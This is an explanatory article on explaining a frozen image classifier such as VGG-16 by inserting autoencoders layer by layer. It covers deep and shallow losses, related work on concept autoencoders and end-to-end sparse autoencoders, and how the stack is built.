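# Explaining a convolutional network with autoencoders trained layer by layer inside it

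## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Layer-by-layer autoencoding is a way to explain the decisions of an image classifier that has already been trained. For example, a convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, might output the probability that a street photograph contains a pedestrian. An engineer records the numbers that one of its early layers computes for many photographs, then trains a small second network, an autoencoder, to compress those numbers into a code and rebuild them from it. She inserts the autoencoder at that layer, so that all later layers work from the rebuilt numbers, trains another autoencoder on a deeper layer of the altered network, and so on towards the output. Each channel of each code counts as a candidate concept. For a given photograph, the user gets a list of concepts ranked by their estimated effect on the network's answer.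 Each concept is shown as a small image of where in the photograph it is active, next to other photographs whose images for that concept look most similar. The user has to work out from these what the concept is.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), of the company Charles River Analytics, describe the method in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. DARPA, the US military research agency, funded the work through an explainability programme. For one pedestrian detector, they rank fourteen concepts by average effect. They interpret the second as the outline of a person and the last as feet, so whether feet are visible seems to matter little to that detector. They chose these names themselves after looking at the images. The autoencoders learn without any labels for body parts.

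The *target network* is the network to be explained. Calling it "deployed" means only that its training is over and its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay frozen throughout. The *stack* is the set of autoencoders inserted at successive layers of the target network. It is "partly trained" when some of these autoencoders are in place and others do not exist yet.

### Layers, channels and codes

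One of the networks that Harradon and colleagues explained was VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides a set of filters over its input, and each filter covers 3 by 3 positions at a time. The filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the products, and a function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. The grid of results from one filter is a *channel*, and each number in it is an *activation*. The first layer has 64 channels, so it produces about 3.2 million activations per image. Between groups of layers, a pooling step halves the height and width of the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, while the number of channels rises in stages to 512. Three further layers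 turn the last grids into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

An activation depends on a limited part of the image, its *receptive field*. In the first layer this is 3 by 3 pixels. An activation in the second layer depends on a 3 by 3 block of first-layer positions, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and a third such layer would cover 7 by 7. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster, and in the last of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers it is 196 by 196 pixels, most of the image. A channel in an early layer can therefore respond to an edge or a patch of colour, but not to a whole person unless the person appears very small.

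An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its input. The encoder turns the input into a *code*, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. If the code had unlimited room, the network could simply copy the input, which would reveal nothing, so the designer restricts the code. One restriction is to make the code small, and another is *sparsity*, a training penalty that pushes most code values to zero so that any one image activates only a few of them. In the 2018 method, the input is one layer's activations, and the code is also a set of grids, with one feature image per code channel. Harradon and colleagues discarded the many feature images that sparsity left at zero for every photograph.

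The rebuilt activations are never exactly right, and the more serious errors are those that change the answer. A suitable yardstick is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the target network gives the classes probabilities $p_i$, and the same network with an autoencoder inserted gives $q_i$, then

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

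Suppose the target network gives 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "no pedestrian", and the autoencoded network gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037. Both networks still classify the image as "pedestrian", so counting correct answers would not reveal the change. If the autoencoded network gave 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be 0.368, ten times as large, and if its probabilities matched the target network's, it would be zero. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and exchanging them in the first example gives 0.044. The training of each autoencoder minimises this divergence together with other terms.

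### Why the network's own channels make poor concepts

Harradon and colleagues use autoencoders to obtain concepts because people do not ask questions about neurons. Using the target network's channels as concepts would be simpler. They grant that a causal account in terms of single neurons would be technically correct, since anyone with access to the network can set a neuron to a new value and record what happens to the output. "The network found a pedestrian because it found a head" is a more useful explanation because it implies that painting out the head would change the probability of a pedestrian. Nobody can test that claim if all they can change is numbered neurons. The channels are also numerous, with 4,224 in the convolutional layers of VGG-16.

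Many channels also do not stand for any one thing. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a channel near the end of ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They compared which channels of the preceding layer drive it in each case and found a cosine similarity of 0.47 between the two patterns, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This suggests that the channel combines two separate detectors rather than responding to something clocks and cauliflowers share. Such a channel is called *polysemantic*. A common hypothesis attributes this to superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability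 for Neural Networks* (2026), neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

Harradon and colleagues also give a more general argument, which does not depend on any particular channel being muddled. Suppose we insert two extra linear layers into a network, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ that are inverses of each other. The first mixes the channels and the second restores them, so the later layers compute exactly what they did before. For example, if two channels have activations (3, 1) at some position, $W_1$ might replace them with their sum and difference, (4, 2). $W_2$ then takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives (3, 1) again. The enlarged network always gives the same output as the old one, but the activations after $W_1$ are a different set of variables. Since $W_1$ can be any invertible matrix, the output does not determine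 which set is the right one for describing the network. Harradon and colleagues conclude that the given activations have no special relevance, and that one may as well look for the transformation of them that people understand best.

This is correct as a statement about the output, but the network's own channels could still be easier to understand than an arbitrary mixture of them, and there is good evidence that they are. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) in effect ran the inserted-matrix experiment. They took the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, here trained to recognise scenes, and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix. This lost no information, because the inverse rotation would restore the originals. They then compared each channel's strongest responses with image regions labelled with particular objects, parts, materials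 and colours, and counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one channel. The rotation reduced this count by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same work, reports a significant loss in both networks it tested.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) offer a possible reason in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. A matrix and its inverse cancel when applied in succession, but a ReLU between them prevents this unless the matrix only reorders the channels and rescales them by positive factors. A ReLU network therefore has preferred axes. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of its blocks, rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable units, although that network had far fewer of them even before rotation.

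An autoencoder's concepts therefore have to be clearer than the original channels, which is a stricter test than the inserted-matrix argument implies. Being clearer than a random mixture would prove little. The original channels do leave room for improvement. In the scene-recognising AlexNet, human raters confirmed an earlier description for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer and for only 57 of the 96 in the first. Unlike the pair of matrices, an autoencoder also changes the signal passing through it, because a small or sparse code loses information. Hesse and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders for this, since in their view they only approximate the original network. Their own technique splits a polysemantic channel in two without changing the network's output, though so far it works for only one kind of polysemantic channel.

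### Three demands on a set of concepts

Harradon and colleagues want their concepts to be few in number, recognisable and sufficient. Having few concepts leaves a person little to inspect. For images, a concept is recognisable if it is active in connected areas that show a consistent visual feature. The concepts are sufficient if together they contain everything needed for the target network's classification. This last requirement is based on a formal condition with two parts. A causal model written in terms of the concepts should assign the same joint probabilities to inputs and outputs as one written in terms of all the neurons, and both models should predict the same effects when someone alters the input.

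The demands for sufficiency and economy are easy to meet together. The final probability of "pedestrian", used as the only concept, meets both but explains nothing. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) had already pointed to this degenerate case in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. Recognisability is harder to achieve because nobody has a formula for it. Training can reward substitutes such as smoothness and sparsity in the feature images, but these don't guarantee that a person will recognise anything in them. Harradon and colleagues address that question with sample images and no user study.

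The aim of using few concepts is also hard to reconcile with superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has channels. A code narrower than such a layer must merge some concepts or leave them out. Later work with sparse autoencoders used wider codes instead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), for example, uses a code with many more units than the layer it encodes, and relies on sparsity alone to keep few of them active on any one image. This makes mixed concepts more likely to be separated, but leaves the user with a much longer list of concepts.

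### Earlier methods that it resembles

The closest predecessor is the method of Qi and colleagues, which Harradon and colleagues cite as their model. It attaches a single autoencoder to one layer of a frozen network, usually close to the output, and trains it so that a weighted sum of a few code values reproduces the network's score for one class. Two values were enough for the European goldfinch, and Qi and colleagues interpret them as golden feathers and a red forehead. Their module branches off the network and makes its own prediction, whereas the 2018 method of Harradon and colleagues sends rebuilt activations from several depths back through the remaining layers of the target network.

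Training layer by layer is older still. Around 2006, deep networks that started from random weights often got stuck in poor solutions. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2007) showed that a remedy Geoffrey Hinton and others had just proposed also works with autoencoders. They trained one autoencoder on the raw input, trained a second on the code of the first, and so on up the network, then adjusted all the layers together on the labelled task. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this reduced a deep network's test error from 2.4% to 1.4%. Better random starting weights later reduced the need for this kind of training. Simonyan and Zisserman had started their deeper networks from the layers of a shallower one, but noted after submitting their paper that a better random initialisation made this unnecessary.

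The 2018 method resembles greedy pretraining only in the order in which it trains its autoencoders. Greedy pretraining uses autoencoders to build a network, and the finished classifier doesn't include their decoders. The 2018 method adds autoencoders to an existing network and has to keep the decoders, because the network's next layer takes activations rather than codes as input. Each new autoencoder is therefore trained on the activations that the target network's own layers compute from the previous reconstruction. The method also has no final round of training that adjusts all the weights together.

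This method is easy to confuse with decoding activations back into pixels. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) also trained decoders on the layers of a frozen AlexNet, but they trained them to reconstruct the original photograph. Such a decoder learns to output the average of all natural images that could have produced the given activations, so its output is blurry where the activations no longer determine the details. The decoders could recover colours and the rough positions of objects even from the final class probabilities. When Dosovitskiy and Brox also let training change AlexNet's weights, making the whole network a true autoencoder, the reconstructions from the higher layers improved a great deal, but the encoder was no longer the network they had set out to study.

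Such pictures show what information a layer still contains, which may differ from what the network uses. They can also show details that the features do not contain. Given features computed from greyscale photographs, the decoders often coloured sky and grass correctly because they had learned what photographs generally look like. An autoencoder trained on activations instead reconstructs the layer's activations in their original format, so the rest of the target network can run on its output. An experimenter can therefore set one code channel to zero and measure how much the probability of "pedestrian" changes.

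## Training one autoencoder inside a frozen network

Every autoencoder in a stack learns in the same way. An autoencoder's *insertion site* is the place in the target network where its reconstruction replaces the original activations. In each training step, the frozen layers before the insertion site compute activations $a$ from an image. The remaining layers, which Harradon and colleagues write as a single function $r$, compute the usual class probabilities $r(a)$ from the unchanged activations. Separately, the encoder $c_\theta$ turns $a$ into a code, and the decoder $d_\theta$ turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat a$, where $\theta$ denotes the autoencoder's weights. The same remaining layers then compute a second set of probabilities, $r(\hat a)$, from the reconstruction.

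The images don't need labels, because the reference is the target network's output. If the target network classifies a lamp post as a pedestrian, a good autoencoder should preserve that error, because the method is meant to explain the network.

The training program then computes a *loss*, a number that shrinks as the autoencoder improves, and the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the class probabilities and works back one layer at a time. The layers after the insertion site are frozen, but the gradient still passes through them because their fixed weights determine how a change in the reconstruction alters their output. The gradient then reaches the reconstruction, the decoder and finally the encoder. Backpropagation stops there because the layers before the insertion site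 contain nothing to adjust. An optimiser then moves each weight in $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves every other weight unchanged.

### Matching the activations and matching the answer

Harradon and colleagues measure the error of a reconstruction in two places. The *shallow loss* is the sum of the absolute differences between the activations and their reconstruction, known as the L1 norm of the error. The *deep loss* is the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities:

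$$L_{shallow} = |d_\theta(c_\theta(a)) - a|_1$$

$$L_{deep} = KL\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(d_\theta(c_\theta(a)))\big)$$

A small example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a layer has only three activations, (2, 1, 3). The remaining layers compute a score for "pedestrian" equal to twice the first activation minus twice the second, and the score for "no pedestrian" is always zero. The third activation has no effect. The two scores are then 2 and 0, which softmax converts into probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Here are three possible reconstructions:

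| Reconstruction | Shallow loss | Probability of "pedestrian" | Deep loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.881 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.328 |
| (3, 2, 3) | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |

The reconstructions (2, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3) have the same shallow loss, but only (1, 1, 3) damages the answer. The reconstruction (3, 2, 3) has twice their shallow loss and still gives exactly the right probabilities, because its two errors cancel.

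The two losses also have different gradients. Starting from (1, 1, 3), the only way to reduce the shallow loss is to raise the first activation. For the deep loss, the derivative with respect to the "pedestrian" score is the error in the probability, 0.500 − 0.881 = −0.381. Multiplying this by each activation's weight in the score gives −0.762 for the first activation, 0.762 for the second and 0 for the third. If gradient descent acted on the activations directly, it would raise the first and lower the second by equal amounts, although the second is already correct. It would end at (1.5, 0.5, 3), which gives the correct probability even though the first two activations are wrong.

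Harradon and colleagues give the deep loss a much larger weight than the shallow loss, so that the decoder can return slightly altered activations as long as the important activations in later layers stay the same. They think this flexibility lets the autoencoder learn codes that are easier to interpret. This is plausible, but they don't compare codes trained with and without the deep loss or report how low any autoencoder's deep loss fell.

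The ratio of the two weights would be hard to interpret even if it were published, because the shallow loss sums errors over all activations, while the deep loss is a single divergence per image. In the first layer of VGG-16, with about 3.2 million activations, an average error of 0.001 gives a shallow loss of about 3,200. In the earlier pedestrian example, the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a deep loss of only 0.037. Even with a thousand times the weight, the deep loss would add far less to the total than the shallow loss, unless the program averages the shallow loss over the activations.

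### Terms that shape the feature images

The shallow and deep losses put no direct pressure on the code to look like anything in particular. For that, Harradon and colleagues add an interpretability loss, which consists of a sparsity term, a total-variation term and a cross-entropy term. The full loss is

$$L = \lambda_{shallow}L_{shallow} + \lambda_{deep}L_{deep} + \lambda_{interpretability}L_{interpretability},$$

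where each $\lambda$ is a weight that the experimenter sets by hand. They give no formulas for the interpretability terms, so what follows relies on the usual definitions.

A sparsity penalty is usually the sum of the absolute code values. Any non-zero value in a feature image then adds to the loss, and it survives training only if it reduces the other losses by more than it adds. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring positions. For example, a row of a feature image with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and another with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 both have a sparsity penalty of 3, but the total variation is 2 for the unbroken row and 5 for the scattered one. Penalising total variation therefore favours connected patches, which fits the requirement that a concept be active in connected areas. A drawback is that it also heavily penalises finely patterned concepts,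 such as the bars of a fence.

Harradon and colleagues don't specify which two distributions the cross-entropy term compares, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose. The terms together are meant to make the features smooth and independent of one another, and the cross-entropy term is probably there for independence. One way to achieve this would be to scale each feature image so that its values add up to one, treat it as a distribution over positions, and penalise pairs of images that are active in the same places.

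Harradon and colleagues set the weights by inspecting the results and changing the values by factors of ten until the output seemed reasonable, which took one or two rounds for each dataset. The search may have been short because the method tolerates a wide range of weights, or because their standard was loose. In either case, because they adjusted the training until the results looked right, their tidy sample feature images are weak evidence that the target network itself works with tidy concepts.

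The encoder and decoder each have three convolutional layers, so a concept can depend on a larger area than the channels it comes from. With 3 by 3 filters, for example, each code value would combine activations from a block of 7 by 7 positions. *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking* (2019) reuses the three-part loss with a smaller autoencoder, which has two convolutional layers on each side and a narrow one in the middle meant to merge scattered features into concepts.

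### Predicting the answer from a few concepts

The Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder of Qi and colleagues also balances the answer against the activations, but it takes a shortcut, predicting the score for one class before softmax as a weighted sum of its code values. Let $Z^{(i)}$ be the activations for image $i$, $E$ the encoder, $v$ the weights of the sum, $\hat y^{(i)}$ the network's score, $M$ the number of images, $S_z$ the number of activations and $n$ the number of concepts. The loss is then

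$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\big(v^\top E(Z^{(i)})-\hat y^{(i)}\big)^2+\frac{\beta}{S_z}\sum_{k}\ln(1+q\,Q_k)+\frac{\eta}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l}\sum_{l'\neq l}\left(\frac{E_l^\top E_{l'}}{\|E_l\|\,\|E_{l'}\|}\right)^2,$$

with $\beta$, $\eta$ and $q$ as adjustable constants.

The sum over images measures *faithfulness*, the agreement between the predicted and real scores. In the sum over activations, $Q_k$ is the average squared error in rebuilding activation $k$. For the same total error, the logarithm makes this sum smaller when the error is concentrated in a few activations than when it is spread across many. With $q = 1$, two activations with an error of 1 each contribute 2 ln 2, or 1.39, whereas errors of 2 and 0 contribute ln 3, or 1.10. Training therefore rebuilds some activations well and others poorly. Qi and colleagues want this because many activations are unrelated to the class in question.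 The word "sparse" in the name refers to this selective reconstruction, and the code itself need not be sparse.

The sum over pairs of concepts is the *pull-away term*, which Qi and colleagues took from work on image generation. $E_l$ lists the values of concept $l$ for all training images, and the fraction is the cosine similarity between two such lists. A pair contributes 1 if the two concepts' values are exactly proportional across the images, and 0 if the concepts are never active on the same image. The term discourages the autoencoder from using several concepts for the same thing.

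Qi and colleagues tested this loss on a VGG-19 network that distinguishes 200 kinds of birds. For each kind, they trained a separate five-concept autoencoder attached to a layer of 4,096 activations near the output. On test images, the predicted score differed from the real one by 0.17 on average, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50. Replacing the real score with the prediction left 99.99% of the classifications unchanged.

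Qi and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the loss missing, which Harradon and colleagues did not do. A conventional autoencoder that learned only to rebuild the activations had an error of 4.0 in the score, and only 69% of the classifications stayed the same. With so few code values, rebuilding the activations and preserving the answer were clearly different tasks. A network trained only to predict the score did slightly better than the full loss, with an error of 0.13, but its concepts were less distinct. Qi and colleagues used ExcitationBP to trace each concept back to the pixels as a heatmap, and measured how the heatmap spreads over fifteen labelled parts of the bird and the background. They measured this spread as an entropy, whose exponential is roughly the number of parts that a concept covers. That number is about 7 for the full loss, 11 for the network trained only on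 the score, and 13 for a single heatmap of the class score. They advise using such numbers only to compare methods, because six of the parts lie close together on the head. On photographs of rooms, the concepts were hardly more localised than the single heatmap, and 95% of the classifications stayed the same.

In another test, Qi and colleagues blacked out everything outside the highlighted areas, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, and ran the classifier on the resulting images. Its accuracy on thirty kinds of birds was 88% with the original photographs, 84% with the areas highlighted by the five concept heatmaps kept, and 67% with the areas highlighted by the single heatmap kept. Five heatmaps may preserve more of the bird than one, so this result supports the completeness of the concepts more than their precision.

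The shortcut works poorly in early layers. A version with three convolutional layers in the encoder and three in the decoder missed the score by 4.0 on test images at the last pooling layer of VGG-19 and by 10.9 at the first. On training images the errors were 2.8 and 2.6, so the early version had largely memorised its examples. A predictor attached that early has to learn most of the classification by itself, from very few images of each bird. Similarly, Harradon and colleagues consider their deep loss especially helpful at shallow layers because a linear classifier is unlikely to succeed with simple edge detectors. In their method, the frozen layers do the rest of the classifying.

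Qi and colleagues also ran a study with thirty participants. Each participant sorted batches of ten unlabelled pictures into groups, either without help, with one heatmap per picture, or with seven concept heatmaps. Some batches showed four similar-looking species of gull, and others showed four types of breast cancer cell. The score was the *purity* of the groups, which is highest when each group contains only one class. The classes were the network's own predictions, so a high score means that people could sort the pictures as the network does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

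For the gulls, average purity was 56% without help, 62% with one heatmap and 72% with the concepts. For the cells, the figures were 75%, 70% and 79%. People did significantly better with the concepts than with the single heatmap in both cases, but for the cells they did not do significantly better than without help. Another fourteen people used a different kind of single heatmap and did no better, averaging 58% for the gulls and 69% for the cells. These results are evidence that a few learned concepts can help people predict a classifier's behaviour when the task is hard for them. But the study used heatmaps of concepts from the end of a network, and its results may not carry over to feature images from the early layers.

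### What training on the output changes

Experiments on a language model show in much more detail what a deep loss does. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 small, a model that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their SAEs had up to 46,080 code units, called *features* in this literature, for 768 activations, and all the SAEs were trained with a sparsity penalty. This setting is very different from a convolutional network with a small code, but the choice between matching activations and matching outputs is the same.

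They compared SAEs that differed only in the loss. A *local* SAE minimises the squared error between the activations and their reconstruction. An *end-to-end* SAE minimises only the KL divergence at the output of the model. For a third type, they added a term for the activations in later layers. They measured the damage from inserting an SAE by the increase in cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. This loss was 3.139 without an SAE. The table lists the average number of active features per token for SAEs that cause roughly similar damage, with the increase in loss in brackets.

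| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.145) | 27.5 (0.144) | 36.8 (0.125) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

In layer 6, the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5 active features to match the damage caused by a local SAE with 69.4. With the same number of active features, both kinds of output-trained SAE caused less than 45% as much damage as a local SAE. Giving the local SAE a larger code or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference, so the gap doesn't come from the extra computation that end-to-end training requires.

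Braun and colleagues found a case where a local SAE uses many features for little benefit. In layer 10, 593 local features point away from the direction (a fixed weighted combination of activations) in which the activations vary most, compared with only two features of the SAE trained with later activations. To test whether this direction matters, Braun and colleagues replaced its value at every token except the first with the value from a different text. The model's output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tried. The local SAE reproduced the direction accurately because errors in that direction account for much of the squared error, even though the model hardly uses it.

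This supports the reasoning behind the 2018 deep loss, but end-to-end training also had the weakness illustrated by the reconstruction (1.5, 0.5, 3). An end-to-end SAE left the activations in later layers much further from the originals than a local SAE did, although the final probabilities were about as good. End-to-end SAEs also learned quite different features when trained again from a different random seed, whereas local SAEs found similar features each time. Many sets of features can evidently lead to the same output, so a good match at the output is not enough to identify the ones the model uses.

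Part of the deviation is due to scale. In layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activation vectors, compared with 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 normalises activations before using them, so a shortened vector can have much the same effect as the original. Correcting for length reduced the deviations considerably, but the end-to-end SAE still deviated most. VGG-16 has no normalisation step of this kind, so an autoencoder inserted there would have less freedom to shrink its output.

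To keep the later activations close to the originals, Braun and colleagues added the term

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\big\|^2,$$

where $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ the number of layers, and $\hat a^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ the activations in layer $k$ with and without the SAE. The sum leaves out layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can still drop whatever the later layers ignore. This largely solved the problem. In later layers the deviations became almost as small as for a local SAE, and different seeds again gave similar features. The cost was moderate. With just under 40 active features per token in layer 6, the damage was 0.124 with the additional term and 0.099 without it, compared with 0.228 for a local SAE with 43 active features.

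A related idea had already appeared for image classifiers in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018). Its encoder turns a classifier's activations into features for parts of objects, and its decoder includes two layers that reproduce the outputs of two later layers of the classifier. These two layers are trained with the rest of the decoder, whereas Braun and colleagues use the frozen model to compute the later activations.

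Harradon and colleagues' 2018 method has no loss term for later activations. Only its shallow loss, which has a low weight, keeps the reconstruction near the original. This weak constraint matters more in a stack than with a single autoencoder, because the next autoencoder takes its input from the altered signal.

### Adding the output loss at the end of training

End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues between 2 and 3.5 times as long as local training. Each end-to-end step requires running the original model, running it again with the SAE inserted, and doing a backward pass. A local SAE can learn from stored activations, which the experimenter computes once, shuffles and reuses for other SAEs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that for six SAEs in a middle layer, end-to-end training can multiply the compute needed to obtain activations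 by up to 48.

Karvonen instead trains on squared error first and adds the KL divergence only for a short finetune at the end, which in the main comparison covered the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. For SAEs in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, the finetune reduced the loss increase from inserting the SAE by 20 to 50%. The whole procedure took about half as long as training on both losses throughout, and in most settings the result was as good or better. For the sparsest SAE, with 20 active features per token, the finetune did worse than full end-to-end training and had not finished converging. With 160 active features, squared error alone matched or slightly outperformed full end-to-end training, though the finetune still brought some benefit. An output loss therefore seems to matter most when few features are active.

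Karvonen's mixture is closer to the 2018 loss than to that of Braun and colleagues because it keeps a reconstruction term at the insertion site. It also needs no hand-tuned weights. Karvonen found that squared error and KL divergence could differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. For each batch, the program therefore multiplies the divergence by the current ratio of squared error to divergence, so that both contribute equally, and then halves the sum. If the squared error is 200 and the divergence 0.5, the divergence is multiplied by 400 and the total is again 200. Because the total equals the squared error, the balance between reconstruction and sparsity from the first phase carries over to the finetune. In one experiment, finetuning on the divergence alone gave virtually the same loss at the output but a much worse reconstruction.

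Much of the error that the finetune removes seems to be simple. Karvonen also tried a very limited finetune, which changes each of the SAE's weight matrices only by a rank-2 matrix, and obtained more than half of the full finetune's improvement. This suggests that local training finds mostly useful features but combines them slightly wrongly.

It is less clear whether the features become easier to understand. Braun and colleagues had one language model describe each feature in words and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. Among SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions, those trained on the output and later activations scored higher than local ones in layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference in layer 10. Karvonen used SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes removing a spurious correlation from a classifier and changing one fact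 about a city without changing others. The finetune improved some scores and lowered others, and which ones depended on the type of SAE. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower than the other SAEs on several tests, even though they did similar damage to the model's predictions.

Karvonen suspects that the order of the data is partly responsible, because end-to-end training has to process neighbouring tokens together and can't shuffle them. But increasing the batch from 2 to 32 text sequences, which should dilute this effect, hardly changed the scores of finetuned SAEs. Karvonen did not repeat that check for full end-to-end training. Another possible explanation is that end-to-end features are closer to what the model computes, but features that are easier to separate and name score higher on the tests.

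## Adding the autoencoders one after another

A single autoencoder supplies concepts for one depth of the target network. Harradon and colleagues build a stack by working from the shallowest insertion site towards the output. Written out in full, the procedure is:

1. Copy the target network. Call the copy the working network $g$ and freeze all its weights.
2. Go to the shallowest insertion site that has no autoencoder yet.
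3. Create an autoencoder for this site with random weights $\theta$.
4. Run batches of images through $g$ as far as the site to get the activations $\tilde a$ that arrive there.
5. Train the autoencoder on these activations with the three-part loss, updating only $\theta$. Call its reconstruction $\hat a$.
6. Freeze $\theta$ and insert the autoencoder into $g$, so that all later layers work from $\hat a$.
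7. If a site is still empty, go back to step 2. Otherwise, $g$ is the finished autoencoded network.

At the shallowest site, $\tilde a$ is a *clean input*, meaning the unmodified target network would compute the same activations. At every later site it is a *propagated input*, because the signal has already passed through at least one autoencoder. Any difference between the clean and the propagated input comes from the earlier reconstructions.

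Working from shallow to deep is practical because an autoencoder changes only what comes after it, so inserting a deeper one doesn't alter the inputs of those already trained. In the opposite order, every insertion would change those inputs. A drawback is that the autoencoders have to be trained one at a time, and retraining the shallowest means retraining all the others. In 2018, Harradon and colleagues reported short stacks of three or four autoencoders per network, although their ranking of concepts for VGG-16 has entries from five levels.

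### A chain of codes

It would be simpler to leave the target network alone and attach an autoencoder to each site from the side. Insertion makes the codes depend on each other in a way that side-attached autoencoders cannot. Let $f_1$ be the layers before the first site, $f_k$ the layers between site $k-1$ and site $k$, and $r$ the layers after the last site $n$. For an image $x$, the autoencoded network computes

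$$z_1 = c_1(f_1(x)), \qquad z_{k+1} = c_{k+1}\big(f_{k+1}(d_k(z_k))\big), \qquad p = r(d_n(z_n)),$$

where $z_k$ is the code at site $k$ and $p$ the class probabilities. The image appears only in the formula for $z_1$. Each later code is a function of the code before it, so the codes form a causal chain from the image to the answer. Two images with the same code at one site must have the same codes at all later sites and the same class probabilities.

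This fails if the autoencoders are only attached from the side, not inserted into the network. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, which are (3, 1) for one photograph and (3, 5) for another. The code keeps only the first number, and the decoder always fills in 2 for the second. The next layer adds the two numbers. With the autoencoder inserted, the sum is 5 for both photographs. In the unmodified network, the sums are 4 and 8, so an autoencoder attached there could give different codes to two photographs that have identical codes at the earlier layer. No earlier concept would represent that difference. Setting an earlier concept to zero would also have no effect on the later code, because nothing computed from the earlier code would flow back into the network.

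The chain also keeps the causal diagram small. Four sites with twenty concepts each allow 2,400 possible arrows from a concept to one at a deeper site, but only 1,200 if direct connections are limited to neighbouring sites. Harradon and colleagues rely on this restriction when they fit a Bayesian network in which each concept depends only on concepts at the previous site. The chain guarantees the restriction only for the full code, with every channel and position, and not for the averages over each feature image that they use as variables.

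However, the chain describes the autoencoded network, not the target network. In the example, the target network may well treat sums of 4 and 8 differently, and an explanation based on the chain would miss this. The explanation is only as good as the match between the two networks, which depends on how much reconstruction errors grow through the stack.

The chain also requires the whole signal to pass through each code. The VGG networks meet this condition because each layer takes input only from the layer before it. ResNet-50 has *skip connections*, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the autoencoder is inside the block, the skip connection carries the original activations past it, so the next code depends on those activations as well as on the code inside the block. Inserting the autoencoder after the addition avoids this, because everything there passes through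 one set of activations. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. This sum bypasses the components inside each layer, so replacing one of them never gives a complete chain.

### Choices that the 2018 description leaves open

Harradon and colleagues describe the order of training in one sentence, so anyone who reproduces the method has to decide whether the finished autoencoders stay frozen, which activations a new autoencoder should reconstruct, and which class probabilities it should preserve. The pseudocode above assumes that finished autoencoders stay frozen and leaves the other two questions open. Their phrase "trained autoencoder" suggests that an autoencoder's training is over once it is in place, but they do not mention freezing.

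For the other two choices, let $a$ be the clean activations at the new site and $\tilde a$ the propagated ones. The shallow loss can compare the reconstruction $\hat a$ with either of them:

$$|\hat a - \tilde a|_1 \quad\text{or}\quad |\hat a - a|_1.$$

The deep loss can take its reference from the partly autoencoded network or from the original one:

$$KL\big(r(\tilde a)\,\|\,r(\hat a)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad KL\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(\hat a)\big),$$

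where $r$ now stands for all layers after the new site. Harradon and colleagues use the same symbol for the activations that enter the autoencoder, the activations it should match and the activations behind the reference probabilities. Taken literally, this gives the version with $\tilde a$ in both losses. But their text describes the reference as the output of the original network. At the shallowest site, $a$ and $\tilde a$ are equal and there is no conflict.

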